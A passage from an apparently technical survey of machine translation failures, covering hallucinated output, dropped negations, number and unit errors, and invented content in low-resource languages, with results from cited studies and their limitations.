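The empty mode persisted in much larger networks. Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 general instructions. The mode was an empty response for 70.7 percent of them. It was empty for 16 percent with Alpaca and 7.7 percent with Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further to follow instructions. This training seems to help a good deal, probably because its examples always contain a full answer. The instructions were not translation tasks, and all three models date from 2023.

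More recent work has tested a weaker form of the problem, whether the more probable of two translations is also the better one. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, studied Tower, a family of language models specialized in translation. Beam search with a beam size of 5 gave worse translations than drawing ten random samples and using a quality estimation model to pick one. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but hardly changed how well their probabilities matched human quality ratings.

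The researchers then trained the models to bring probability into line with quality. For each of about 2,000 English sentences, they collected 16 translations, scored them with a quality estimation model, and adjusted the network so that its probabilities rose and fell with the scores. Afterwards, a beam of 5 did about as well as choosing the best of 100 samples. The gains also appeared on metrics that had played no part in the training, which suggests that the models had not just learned to score well on one metric. Human raters compared 200 translations from English to Chinese and preferred the retrained model's version 106 times and the original's 32 times. Training can therefore reduce the mismatch between probability and quality. Most of the improvement in Chinese came from fixing minor to major errors in grammar, wording or tone, so it is less clear how much faithfulness improved.

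A modest beam is still useful for many current systems. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than random sampling from language models. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested beams of up to 7 with Meta's translation model NLLB-200, and roughly half of 124 target languages benefited from the widest. They left out very wide beams because of the earlier findings. Too narrow a beam can also cut a translation short. A system for Nawatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico, sometimes stopped in the middle of a word. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) reports that widening the beam from 4 to 8 eliminated the problem in a set of short test inputs, because the complete word then stayed in the search long enough to outscore the fragment.

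None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 ran exact search on a language model, so they cannot show how often its most probable translation would be empty. For the strongest systems, the question has lost much of its practical importance because their developers no longer look for the most probable translation. In their entry for the 2026 WMT competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate a text eight times, with each attempt meant to improve on the one before. Gemini then compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the best win-loss record became the translation. Its instructions were to choose the more accurate and more natural version, which left the balance between accuracy and naturalness to Gemini.

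## Experiments that provoke invented content

Translations with no connection to the source are rare in ordinary use, so researchers usually have to cause them in order to study them. They add stray words to the source, put wrong translations into the training data, test a system on unfamiliar kinds of text, or make it continue a translation that begins wrongly.

### Adding one word to the source

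In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) proposed the term "hallucinations" for output "completely untethered from the source material". They were able to provoke such output in many common neural system designs.

*Hallucination*, an online summary of this research, describes the procedure for German-to-English translation. The system first translated an ordinary sentence, and the researchers discarded the sentence if the translation was poor. They then inserted a single token, such as a common word, a rare word or a punctuation mark, and had the system translate the sentence again. If the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one, they counted it as a hallucination.

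The researchers could make a small recurrent system hallucinate on 73 percent of the test sentences with greedy search and 48 percent with beam search. For a very small Transformer, the figure was about 15 percent. These figures count every sentence that at least one insertion could break. The researchers had hundreds of tokens to try, so a user who makes one typing error runs a much lower risk. The figures also include output that any reader would reject, such as repeated phrases or text left mostly in German.

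The most effective remedy was to add a disturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training data. It worked best against the kinds of insertion used in training. The researchers also tried a network designed to rule out chaotic behaviour, in case small changes were affecting the decoder too strongly, but this network hallucinated more.

Some systems are also more vulnerable than others. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes inserting an unknown-word symbol into 200 sentences that a Romanian-to-English system had translated well. The paper attributes that system's hallucinations to poor handling of rare words and contrasts it with an Estonian-to-English system that did not hallucinate.

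### Memorized training sentences

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the sentences most easily broken are those that a network has memorized. They measured memorization by comparing networks that had seen a training pair with networks that had not:

mem(*i*) = average score on pair *i* with it in training − average score on pair *i* without it

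The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the output matches the reference. One pair, which translates the German *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94. Networks trained on this pair reproduced the English almost perfectly, while the others got almost nothing right.

The researchers trained ten Transformers, each on a different random portion of a set of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks. They then took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random others, and added 30 common words, one at a time, to the beginning of each. At least one of the words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences, but in only 1 of the random ones. Even among the memorized sentences, only 431 of up to 3,000 insertions caused a hallucination.

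The size of the difference depended on how the researchers measured memorization. When they defined it by exact matches with the reference, the counts were 8 and 4. Many of the most memorized sentences were also odd, with repeated words or lines of arithmetic, which might explain both the memorization and the fragility. To separate the effect of memorization from that of oddness, someone would have to make a network memorize ordinary sentences and then disturb those.

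### Wrong translations in the training data

Raunak and colleagues also tested whether bad training pairs cause hallucinations when nobody alters the source sentence. Programs that collect translated text from the web sometimes pair a sentence with an unrelated one. The researchers created 21,000 such pairs in each of four patterns and added one set at a time to the TED data, where it made up about 12 percent. They then checked the German-to-English translations of 21 sentences by hand. The last column shows the output for a sentence about an unpleasant situation "that we want to avoid in future".

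| Wrong pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | BLEU on TED talks | Sample output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.7 | A correct translation |
| Varied sources, varied translations | 33% hallucinated | 33.8 | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
| Varied sources, 21 repeated translations | 43% hallucinated | 33.3 | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |
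| 21 repeated sources, varied translations | 76% oscillatory | 34.0 | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades, but …" |
| 21 repeated sources, each with one repeated translation | All wrong translations memorized | 33.9 | "that is what she said." |

The type of noise determined how the network failed. When the same few English sentences were paired with thousands of different German ones, the network learned to reuse them, and eight of its nine hallucinations were exact copies of those sentences. When one German sentence had a thousand different translations, the network had no single translation to learn and repeated common phrases instead.

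This is strong evidence that the added pairs caused the hallucinations, because the networks differed only in those pairs. A developer could easily miss the problem, since the ordinary test scores hardly changed. But the test conditions favored hallucination. In the last two rows, the 21 test sentences were the same ones that the researchers had given wrong translations. In the second and third rows, the test sentences were new, but all the added pairs came from a collection other than the TED talks, so the network had seen text of that kind only with wrong translations. A real collection would also contain many correct examples. The effect was also weaker from English to German, where the second and third patterns produced hallucinations for 14 and 10 percent of the sentences.

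Noise can spread from one system to the next, because developers often train a system on another system's output. In one common method, distillation, a network's translations replace the human ones in the training data. Raunak and colleagues used a program to flag suspected hallucinations in such data. It flagged 41 in the original TED pairs, 120 after distillation by the clean network, and 688 after distillation by the network trained with repeated wrong translations. They suggested filtering out bad pairs but did not test this.

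### Correct beginnings and unfamiliar text

During ordinary training, a network predicts each word of a translation from the source and the preceding words of the human translation. In use, it must continue from its own output, which may already be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If a system begins its translation of *er geht ja nicht nach hause* with "The committee", it must continue from an opening that no correct training example pairs with that sentence.

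In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested whether exposure bias causes hallucinations. They trained German-to-English Transformers on medical text and had two German speakers judge the output. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Hallucinations made up 1 to 2 percent of the translations of medical text, but 33 to 35 percent of the translations of software texts, laws, the Koran and subtitles. A line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which reads like a warning from a medicine leaflet.

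To reduce exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich continued the training with a method called minimum risk training. The network produces several translations *y′* of a training sentence *x*, and a program scores each against the human translation *y*. Training then minimizes the expected error,

Σ P(*y′* | *x*) · Δ(*y′*, *y*)

where Δ is 1 minus a sentence-level BLEU score, and the sum runs over four sampled translations. The network therefore learns from complete outputs of its own, including bad ones. The table gives the share of hallucinations on unfamiliar text for the stronger of their two systems.

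| Beam size | Ordinary training | With minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations by about a fifth at the usual beam size of 4 and left quality on medical text unchanged. Exposure bias therefore seems to contribute to hallucination, but the unfamiliar text mattered far more. How much exposure bias contributes is uncertain, because minimum risk training also rewards whole translations for resembling the reference, which might help for reasons unrelated to exposure bias.

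Wang and Sennrich also examined why a hallucination continues once it has begun. They compared the probability that the ordinary network gave to each word of a correct translation with the probability it gave to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a wrong beginning led to no further penalty. This also explains the effect of the beam, since a wide beam is more likely to keep a hallucination through those first words. On medical text, the correct translation had a much larger early advantage.

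### Measuring how much a prediction depends on the source

If a network carries on with a medical sentence regardless of the source, its predictions should depend mainly on its own earlier output. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, found a way to measure this. Their method starts from the network's score for the word it predicts and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it divides every unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one raised it. The total never changes, so when the calculation reaches the input, the shares of the source tokens *x* and the earlier output tokens *y* add up to 1:

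Σᵢ Rₜ(*x*ᵢ) + Σⱼ Rₜ(*y*ⱼ) = 1

For example, when a network predicts *not* after "he does", the source sentence might contribute 0.7 of the prediction, mostly through *nicht*, and "he does" might contribute the other 0.3.

In a Transformer trained on a million English–French sentence pairs, the source's share of the influence on each prediction was highest at the start of the translation and declined as the translation got longer. It dropped sharply for the end-of-sentence marker, so the decision to stop depended less on the source than the choice of words did. This may be one reason why neural systems stop before translating all of the source.

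The researchers then made the network continue from the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source's share fell at every later position, even when that beginning was a single token. They also found that networks trained on more data relied more on the source, and that networks with less exposure bias were less prone to over-relying on their own output.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà added random noise separately to the network's representations of the source and of the earlier output, and recorded how much the predicted probability varied. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a result similar to that of Voita and colleagues. When the researchers provoked hallucinations by adding an unknown-word symbol to the output so far, the network largely ignored the source.

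In both experiments, however, the researchers supplied the faulty beginning of the translation themselves. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) changed only the source text and let the network write the whole translation. They deleted letters, capitalized words or inserted a token in English sentences, and collected 2,200 cases in which the change replaced a good Chinese translation with an unrelated one. For example, a misspelled passage about American Republicans abroad was translated as a notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

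In these hallucinations, the source's share was slightly higher than in the good translations, by about 0.1. But the contributions came from a few source tokens, mainly near the beginning, and hardly changed from one step to the next, whereas in a good translation they shift from word to word. A decoder can therefore produce unrelated text while still depending heavily on a small part of the source. This pattern describes what happens during the failure but doesn't explain why it starts.

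Xu and colleagues also found that the marker at the end of the source made up a similar share of the source's contribution in hallucinations (10.8 percent) and good translations (11.2 percent). This does not support the common belief that hallucinating networks concentrate on that marker.

### Whether provoked failures resemble natural ones

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) argued that researchers had relied too much on artificial conditions. They trained a German-to-English Transformer on two-thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. Professional translators checked 3,415 translations that automatic methods had flagged as suspicious and found 294 hallucinations.

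That is about 0.02 percent of the sentences translated. The true rate must be somewhat higher, since nobody checked the rest, but it is probably far below the 73 percent and 33 percent in the experiments above. Those experiments can help identify causes, but their rates do not apply to clean, familiar text.

The natural hallucinations also took a wider range of forms. Ninety kept some link to the source, as when a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." Another 118 were fully detached, and 86 were repetitive. Raunak and colleagues' work suggests that detached output often copies a training sentence, but only 4 of the 44 different fully detached translations were exact copies. Many of the others contained long stretches of text that were frequent in the training data, so they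 may still be linked to memorization, though less directly.

Most natural hallucinations were also easy to remove. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that the network had produced with low confidence. For each, they generated ten alternatives while switching off random parts of the network, and had a quality estimation model choose one. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 percent, and hallucinations fell to about a third of their previous number. The network could therefore usually produce a correct translation. Fully detached output was the hardest to correct, which fits the idea that the training data plays a larger part in causing it.

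Provoked and natural hallucinations also appear to have something in common. Xu and colleagues trained a small detector only on provoked hallucinations, using the fixed pattern of source contributions. It found 76 percent of the natural ones in a German-to-English test and 86 percent in an English-to-Chinese test. Most of these came from text unlike the training data, so "natural" here means only that nobody had altered the sentences. The detector could miss hallucinations that began with a mistranslated rare word, so the fixed pattern does not cover every case.

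The proposed causes probably work together. Unfamiliar text weakens the network's early preference for the correct translation, and exposure bias then makes it harder to recover from a wrong first word. Noisy or memorized training pairs can supply the sentence the network produces instead. The evidence for noise is the strongest, because researchers added it deliberately and saw the predicted failures. The evidence for memorization is weaker, since it rests on a correlation in one small collection of talks.

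### Language models

Language models can fail in another way, because translation is only one of the things they might do with a text. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model that starts translation. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, using a sparse autoencoder, which converts the 2,304 numbers in the model's internal state at each layer into 16,384 features, few of which are active at once. They found 1,004 features active in at least 60 percent of translation requests, then kept the 45 that pushed the model's state in nearly the same direction.

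Switching off the features of this kind in one layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points. Doubling the strength of one feature lowered the rate from 19.2 to 10.4 percent for Chinese. It also lowered the rate from 42.5 to 29.5 percent for Arabic, even though the researchers had found the feature using only Chinese. Doubling the feature made the model more likely to begin with a phrase such as "Translation:", which seems to commit it to translating.

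These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because another language model judged the output and counted any unfaithful translation as a hallucination. That included empty answers, refusals and text in the wrong language, most of which a reader would notice. The feature seems to control whether the model translates at all, so this result does little to explain why a fluent translation might contain an invented detail.

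Wu and colleagues also used the features to choose training examples. They favoured good translations of sentences that activated the features only weakly. They trained the smallest model on 20,000 English–Chinese pairs and two larger ones on 50,000.

| Model | Hallucination rate before | After training on random pairs | After training on selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 19.2% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
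| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 12.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Ordinary translation training produced most of the reduction. Selecting examples carefully helped the two Gemma models further, but features from the small Gemma model did not help select examples for Llama.

Preference training addresses hallucinations more directly. Developers give the model two translations of the same source, one faithful and one hallucinated, and train it to make the faithful one more probable relative to the other. Ordinary training on human translations includes no examples of what to avoid. The result depends on how the developers choose the rejected translations. The 2024 method that favors translations covering more of the source should penalize translating *er geht ja nicht nach hause* as a sentence about a committee. But "He does not go home because he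 is ill" covers every German word that needs a translation, so a preference based on coverage alone would not train the model to drop the invented illness.

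## Tests for reversed meaning

A translation can reverse the meaning of its source without inventing anything, just by dropping a "not". Because so little of the text changes, most scores are barely affected.

Suppose the reference translation of a medicine leaflet reads "You must not take this medicine if you are pregnant or breastfeeding". One system omits "not". Another gives a correct translation in different words: "Pregnant or breastfeeding women must not take this medicine". These are their BLEU scores, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.

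| | "Not" omitted | Correct, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 11 of 11 | 8 of 9 |
| Matching two-word sequences | 9 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| Matching three-word sequences | 7 of 9 | 4 of 7 |
| Matching four-word sequences | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
| Multiplier for shortness | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 78 | 43 |

The dangerous translation scores far higher than the safe one. In a test set of 2,000 such sentences, omitting one "not" from translations that otherwise matched their references exactly would lower the total score by about 0.01 points.

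### Comparing a correct translation with a reversed one

To measure such errors separately, Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh used the fact that a neural system can calculate a probability for any translation, including one it would never produce. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, describes a contrastive test. The network receives a source sentence *f* and two translations, a human reference and a copy with one deliberate error. It passes if

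P(reference | *f*) > P(altered copy | *f*)

For *er geht ja nicht nach hause*, a system passes if it gives "he does not go home" a higher probability than "he does go home". The method does not suit phrase-based systems, which often cannot build the reference translation from their phrase tables.

Sennrich's test set, LingEval97, has about 97,000 English-to-German pairs. To reverse a meaning, a program inserted or deleted *nicht* ("not"), swapped *ein* ("a") and *kein* ("no"), or added or removed the prefix *un-*. For example, the altered translation of "the timing is uncertain" uses *sicher* ("certain"). The table shows how often Edinburgh's 2016 WMT system gave the reversed version the better score.

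| Word or prefix changed | Negation inserted | Negation deleted |
|---|---|---|
| *nicht* | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| *kein* | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| *un-* | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| All pairs | 1.3% | 7.3% |

Deleted negations were harder to reject than inserted ones in every row. The overall gap depends partly on the mix of pairs, since *nicht* accounts for most of the deletions but few of the insertions. For *nicht* alone, the failure rate was roughly twice as high for deletions as for insertions. One likely reason is that affirmative sentences are more common in the training text, so models assign them a higher probability regardless of the source sentence.

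These differences barely showed in BLEU scores. Three smaller systems scored between 26.0 and 26.7 on the 2016 WMT test set, but their failure rates for a deleted *un-* ranged from 13.5 to 21.2 percent.

A contrastive test does not show what a system would write. Sennrich pointed out that a system can pass and still make the same error in its own translation, or fail and translate correctly. In a test of verb endings, one system failed on a sentence about the footballer Robert Lewandowski because the reference had an unusual word order, but its own translation used the ordinary order and was correct. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, later recommended building the pairs from machine-generated text, which is closer to what systems produce.

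### Negation in actual translations

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) used both approaches. In the contrastive test, the Transformer rejected between 93.2 and 99.8 percent of the reversed German translations, depending on the type of change. For Chinese, it rejected 99.0 percent of translations with an inserted negation and 92.1 percent of those with a deleted one.

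The researchers then checked by hand how the systems translated between 250 and about 560 negations in each direction. Accuracy was 95.7 percent from English to German, 94.8 percent from German to English, 93.4 percent from English to Chinese and 91.7 percent from Chinese to English. In earlier research, the most common error of statistical systems was attaching the negation to the wrong part of the sentence. The Transformers did this less than 1 percent of the time. Their main error in three of the four directions was dropping the negation. For example, the Chinese version of a line from a Sherlock Holmes story, "Unhappily, Murillo heard of", was translated into English as "fortunately, Murillo knew that". From German to English, the system dropped no negations, but it sometimes mistranslated the word being negated.

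Tang and colleagues also examined the network's attention to negation words. Attention weights for correctly translated negations ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, which covered most of the values for dropped ones, so a low weight did not identify an omission. They then calculated attention flow, which treats the attention weights in all the layers as the capacities of connected pipes and estimates how much could pass from a source word to the decoder. The average flow was between 0.70 and 0.91 whether the system had translated the negation or dropped it. The team concluded that enough information reached the decoder, so coverage methods might not be sufficient to prevent these omissions.

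In another experiment, the researchers trained small classifiers to identify negation words from the network's internal states. On Chinese text, a classifier using the encoder's states found 58 percent of them, and one using the decoder's states found 36 percent. The states therefore contain information about negation, though these classifiers could recover only part of it. When the researchers used the classifiers to compare correctly and incorrectly translated sentences, they left out dropped negations, so the results don't show whether the network still encoded a particular "not" that was missing from its translation.

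The training data may be another cause. In about 17 percent of 24.7 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, only one side contained a negation word, often because a human translator had rephrased the sentence. A network could learn from such pairs to leave out negations without learning the rephrasing that preserves the meaning. The 17 percent is a rough estimate, since the word list used to detect negation misclassified 30 of 100 pairs the team checked. The team suggested filtering out the mismatched pairs but did not test this.

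### Differences between languages

Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, compared human scores for translations of sentences with and without negation in the 2018 and 2019 WMT competitions. The best system's score was lower on negated sentences in most language directions, including those involving Turkish, Russian, Estonian, Lithuanian and Gujarati. It was higher for Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh.

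The quality reductions of more than 60 percent that the paper reports are misleading because the scores are standardized so that zero is roughly average, and a small change near zero gives a large percentage. The largest percentage drop, 68.9 percent for Turkish to English, was from 0.045 to 0.014, or about 0.03 standard deviations. The 60.3 percent drop for Lithuanian to English, from 0.234 to 0.093, was more than four times as large in absolute terms.

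The team's manual check of negated sentences is easier to interpret. They counted only glaring errors in the meaning of the negation.

| Translated into English from | Usual form of negation | Sentences with a negation error |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Ending inside the verb | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | Prefix on the verb | 11.0% |
| Russian | Separate word | 8.3% |
| German | Separate word | 7.5% |
| Finnish | Special negative verb | 2.7% |

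In Turkish, "I have not forgotten you" is *Ben seni unut-ma-di-m*, where the only sign of negation is *-ma-* in the middle of the verb. The Finnish negative verb is a separate word and easy to recognize. This difference could plausibly explain the ranking, but five languages are too few to rule out other causes, such as the general weakness of Turkish systems at the time.

In one Lithuanian news item, the lawyer for a dead motorcyclist's family asked a court to overturn an acquittal. In the translation, the lawyer wants "the conviction to be lifted", which is what the defence would want. But Hossain and colleagues found that translations rarely contradicted the reference outright.

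How often negation errors occur overall depends on both the error rate for negated sentences and how common those sentences are. Between 9.6 and 20 percent of the WMT source sentences contained a negation. At the German error rate of 7.5 percent, roughly one news sentence in a hundred would have a negation error. In books, where the researchers put the share of negated sentences at 29 percent, the same error rate would give about two in a hundred. LingEval97 results cannot be used for even this rough estimate, because the failures are not errors in actual translations.

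### Numbers and units

A wrong number or unit is just as easy to overlook. *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) looks for such errors in ordinary news text, using detectors that check translations against explicit rules. If the English has a number followed by "feet", for example, the German must contain a permitted translation of "feet". Only 72 percent of the unit errors flagged by the first version were real, because it also flagged idioms such as "missed by a mile". After two rounds of corrections, a manual check of 100 flagged cases found that all were real errors.

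The researchers ran their detectors on 100,000 English sentences that three commercial systems had translated into German in January 2021, and on a million translated by the winner of the 2021 WMT news competition.

| Errors per 100,000 sentences | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | WMT winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 165 | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| Numerical values | 96 | 11 | 27 | 41 |
| Physical units | 46 | 6 | 15 | 13 |
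| Large numbers (such as "million") | 7 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Currencies | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All types, including others | 318 | 25 | 54 | 123 |

The error totals range from 0.025 to about 0.3 percent of sentences. Microsoft's own system had the fewest errors, but the researchers had an interest in that comparison. The detectors are designed to skip uncertain cases, so they miss some errors. But they also count any change of unit as an error, even a correct conversion of 10 miles to 16 kilometres.

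Some of the errors were serious. In advice that students should "stay 6 feet apart", Google's system translated the distance as *6 Meter*, which is more than three times as far. A quality estimation version of COMET scored a similar error, "six metres" for "six feet", higher than the correct translation (8.73 against 6.00). Only 3 of 100 known unit errors among a million translations were in the worst-scoring tenth, where chance would have put about 10. WMT has run a separate task on detecting critical errors automatically.

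To find more errors, Raunak and colleagues replaced units in existing sentences, for example changing the length of a plesiosaur tooth from 43 millimetres to 43 feet. Their research system made unit errors in 2.2 percent of the altered sentences, while the rate for their systems in ordinary news text was about 0.015 percent. The difference is largely because most news sentences contain no units, though some of it may come from the strangeness of the altered sentences. Developers can use these sentences to find weaknesses, but the 2.2 percent rate is not an estimate of the risk in an ordinary document.

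The same technique partly answered the old complaint that nobody could repair a particular error in a neural system. The researchers generated correct translations with many different units and continued training the system on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. With 20,000 generated examples, unit errors in 100,000 sentences fell from 19 to 2, and BLEU stayed at 31.4. In the few remaining cases, the system had dropped the unit along with a whole clause.

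### Results for language models

Manakhimova, Avramidis and colleagues (2023) used a test suite from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence to compare OpenAI's GPT-4 with specialized neural systems at the 2023 WMT competition. In *Linguistically Motivated Evaluation of the 2023 State-of-the-art Machine Translation*, they report that GPT-4 translated every negation item correctly in both directions between German and English, as did most of its competitors. From English to Russian, GPT-4 got three of the four negation items right. Names and terminology were harder in that direction, with 73.2 percent correct for GPT-4 and 87.3 percent for the best system.

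The perfect negation scores rest on only 19 items from German and 13 from English. A system that mistranslated one negation in ten would still get all 19 right about one time in seven. The researchers also excluded any sentence for which at least one system's output remained unclassified, which removed about 41 percent of the German-to-English items. In the 2024 edition, *Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues again found negation among the easiest categories, and 14 of 21 English-to-German systems scored 100 percent.

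Language models had more trouble with numbers. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten types of numerical expression between Chinese and English, using material from real business data. Chinese, like Korean, has different large units from English, so copying the digits can change the amount. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model, had an error rate as high as 20 percent on large units. According to *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026), most models in that test averaged slightly over 90 percent correct, and none was completely accurate. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was much better than the smaller one at fractions and decimals but worse at ratios and formulae. The test used text selected because it contains numbers, so these rates are not comparable with the SALTED rates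 for all news sentences.

Recent results for simple negation are much better. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models preserved negation almost perfectly. In 44 cases, a model translated a Chinese negative without an explicit "not", for example as "unwilling", which is usually a legitimate rephrasing. Most of the test sentences were very easy, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight", so the result is weaker evidence about idioms or long legal clauses.

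The researchers also found where the models represent negation. They recorded a model's internal state *h* for 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation and averaged the differences:

*d* = average of (*h* for the negative sentence − *h* for the positive sentence)

Adding a multiple of *d* to the model's state while it read a positive sentence usually made the translation negative, and subtracting it while the model read a negative sentence usually removed the negation. With English sentences and a Gemma 3 model of 4 billion parameters, adding a negation worked 98 percent of the time and removing one worked 88 percent of the time. Values of *d* calculated from English also worked on the other languages. These results are stronger evidence than the 2021 classifiers, because they show that the model uses information about negation when it translates. But Nguyen and colleagues counted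 only sentences whose negation the model had originally translated correctly, so the experiment does not explain why a model sometimes loses a "not" when nobody has altered its state.

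## Invented content in languages with little training data

Developers have tens of millions of translated sentences for pairs such as German and English, but far fewer for most languages. Translating directly between 100 languages would take 9,900 separate systems, one for each direction. Multilingual translation models instead use a single network for all directions. They have brought machine translation to many small languages, but systems also invent content most often in these languages.

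### One network for a hundred languages

A multilingual model has one vocabulary of tokens for all its languages, and a marker, ℓ, specifies which language the network should produce. The probability of each output token depends on ℓ as well as on the source *f* and the earlier output. To translate *er geht ja nicht nach hause* into Welsh instead of English, a user changes only ℓ. Developers train the network on many translation directions at once, so that training on one language can improve another. Asturian, for example, has little translated text but is close to Spanish, which has a lot.

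Sharing a network also makes one kind of failure more likely. Suppose the source language makes up a tiny part of the training data and the target is English. The decoder has learned English from dozens of other language pairs, so it can continue almost any English sentence. The encoder, however, turns the unfamiliar source into numbers that carry little usable information. The prediction then comes close to

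P(*e*ₜ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ₋₁, ℓ)

where the source *f* has dropped out. The output is probable English, whatever the source means.

When a model translates from English into a language with little training data, its encoder represents the English well, but its decoder has learned the target language from only a few texts. The decoder's most probable sentences may be ones it memorized from those texts.

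### Religious prophecies from Google Translate

The public saw an extreme form of this in July 2018, when Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* that Reddit users were getting ominous English out of Google Translate by typing "dog" repeatedly and choosing a source language such as Hawaiian. The technology site Motherboard reported that 19 repetitions of "dog", translated from Maori, became a message about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and "Jesus' return". Repetitions of "ag", translated from Somali, produced phrases such as "sons of Gershon" and "name of the LORD".

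Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, told Motherboard that a neural system learns to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs". If the input is very different from the training data, the best output it can find may be fluent but unconnected to the source. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies suggested that the religious content came from the Bible, which Google might have used for training because it exists in many languages and there is relatively little translated text in Somali, Hawaiian and Maori.

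Google's spokesperson said that nonsense input had produced nonsense output, and declined to say whether the training data included religious texts. Colbath's explanation is therefore a conjecture, though a good one for Somali. The output mentioned the sons of Gershon, who are named in Numbers 3:18, and a hundred cubits, a length that appears in Exodus 27:18. The Bible cannot be the source of the output about the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947.

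Anyone who types "dog" 19 times will distrust the translation, but the failure did not always look strange. Given an English question with misplaced spaces, labelled as Somali, the system produced "It is a great way to make it so much better." Someone who saw only that sentence would have no reason to suspect it.

### Hallucination rates by language and direction

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, measured how often such failures occur with ordinary sentences. They tested M2M-100, a family of Meta models that covers 100 languages and was trained on 7.5 billion sentences collected from the web. They also tested SMaLL100, a smaller model that other researchers trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model.

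The main test covered 64 translation directions, between English and 32 other languages, with 2,009 Wikipedia sentences in each. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was detached from the source or repetitive ("oscillatory"). A program estimated how much the source had contributed to each translation. It flagged the translation as detached if that share was as low as in the bottom 0.02 percent of the same model's translations for well-resourced languages, unless another measure rated the meaning as close to the source. It flagged a translation as oscillatory if its most frequent four-word sequence occurred at least two more times than the most frequent four-word sequence in the source.

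| Model | Parameters | Low-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The large model produced no detectable hallucinations in about 20,000 translations between English and German, French, Spanish, Portuguese or Russian. With the eight low-resource languages (Asturian, Azerbaijani, Croatian, Occitan, Pashto, Swahili, Tamil and Welsh), it hallucinated in about one translation in nine. But the median translation direction had a rate of 2.2 percent, so a few directions with very high rates account for most of the hallucinations.

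Low-resource directions also had a larger share of detached output, meaning sentences unrelated to the source. In one case, a Welsh sentence about tourists choosing which landmarks to visit became an English sentence about sets of prime numbers. Other directions more typically produced oscillations, or repeated phrases, so speakers of large languages mostly got errors they could recognize.

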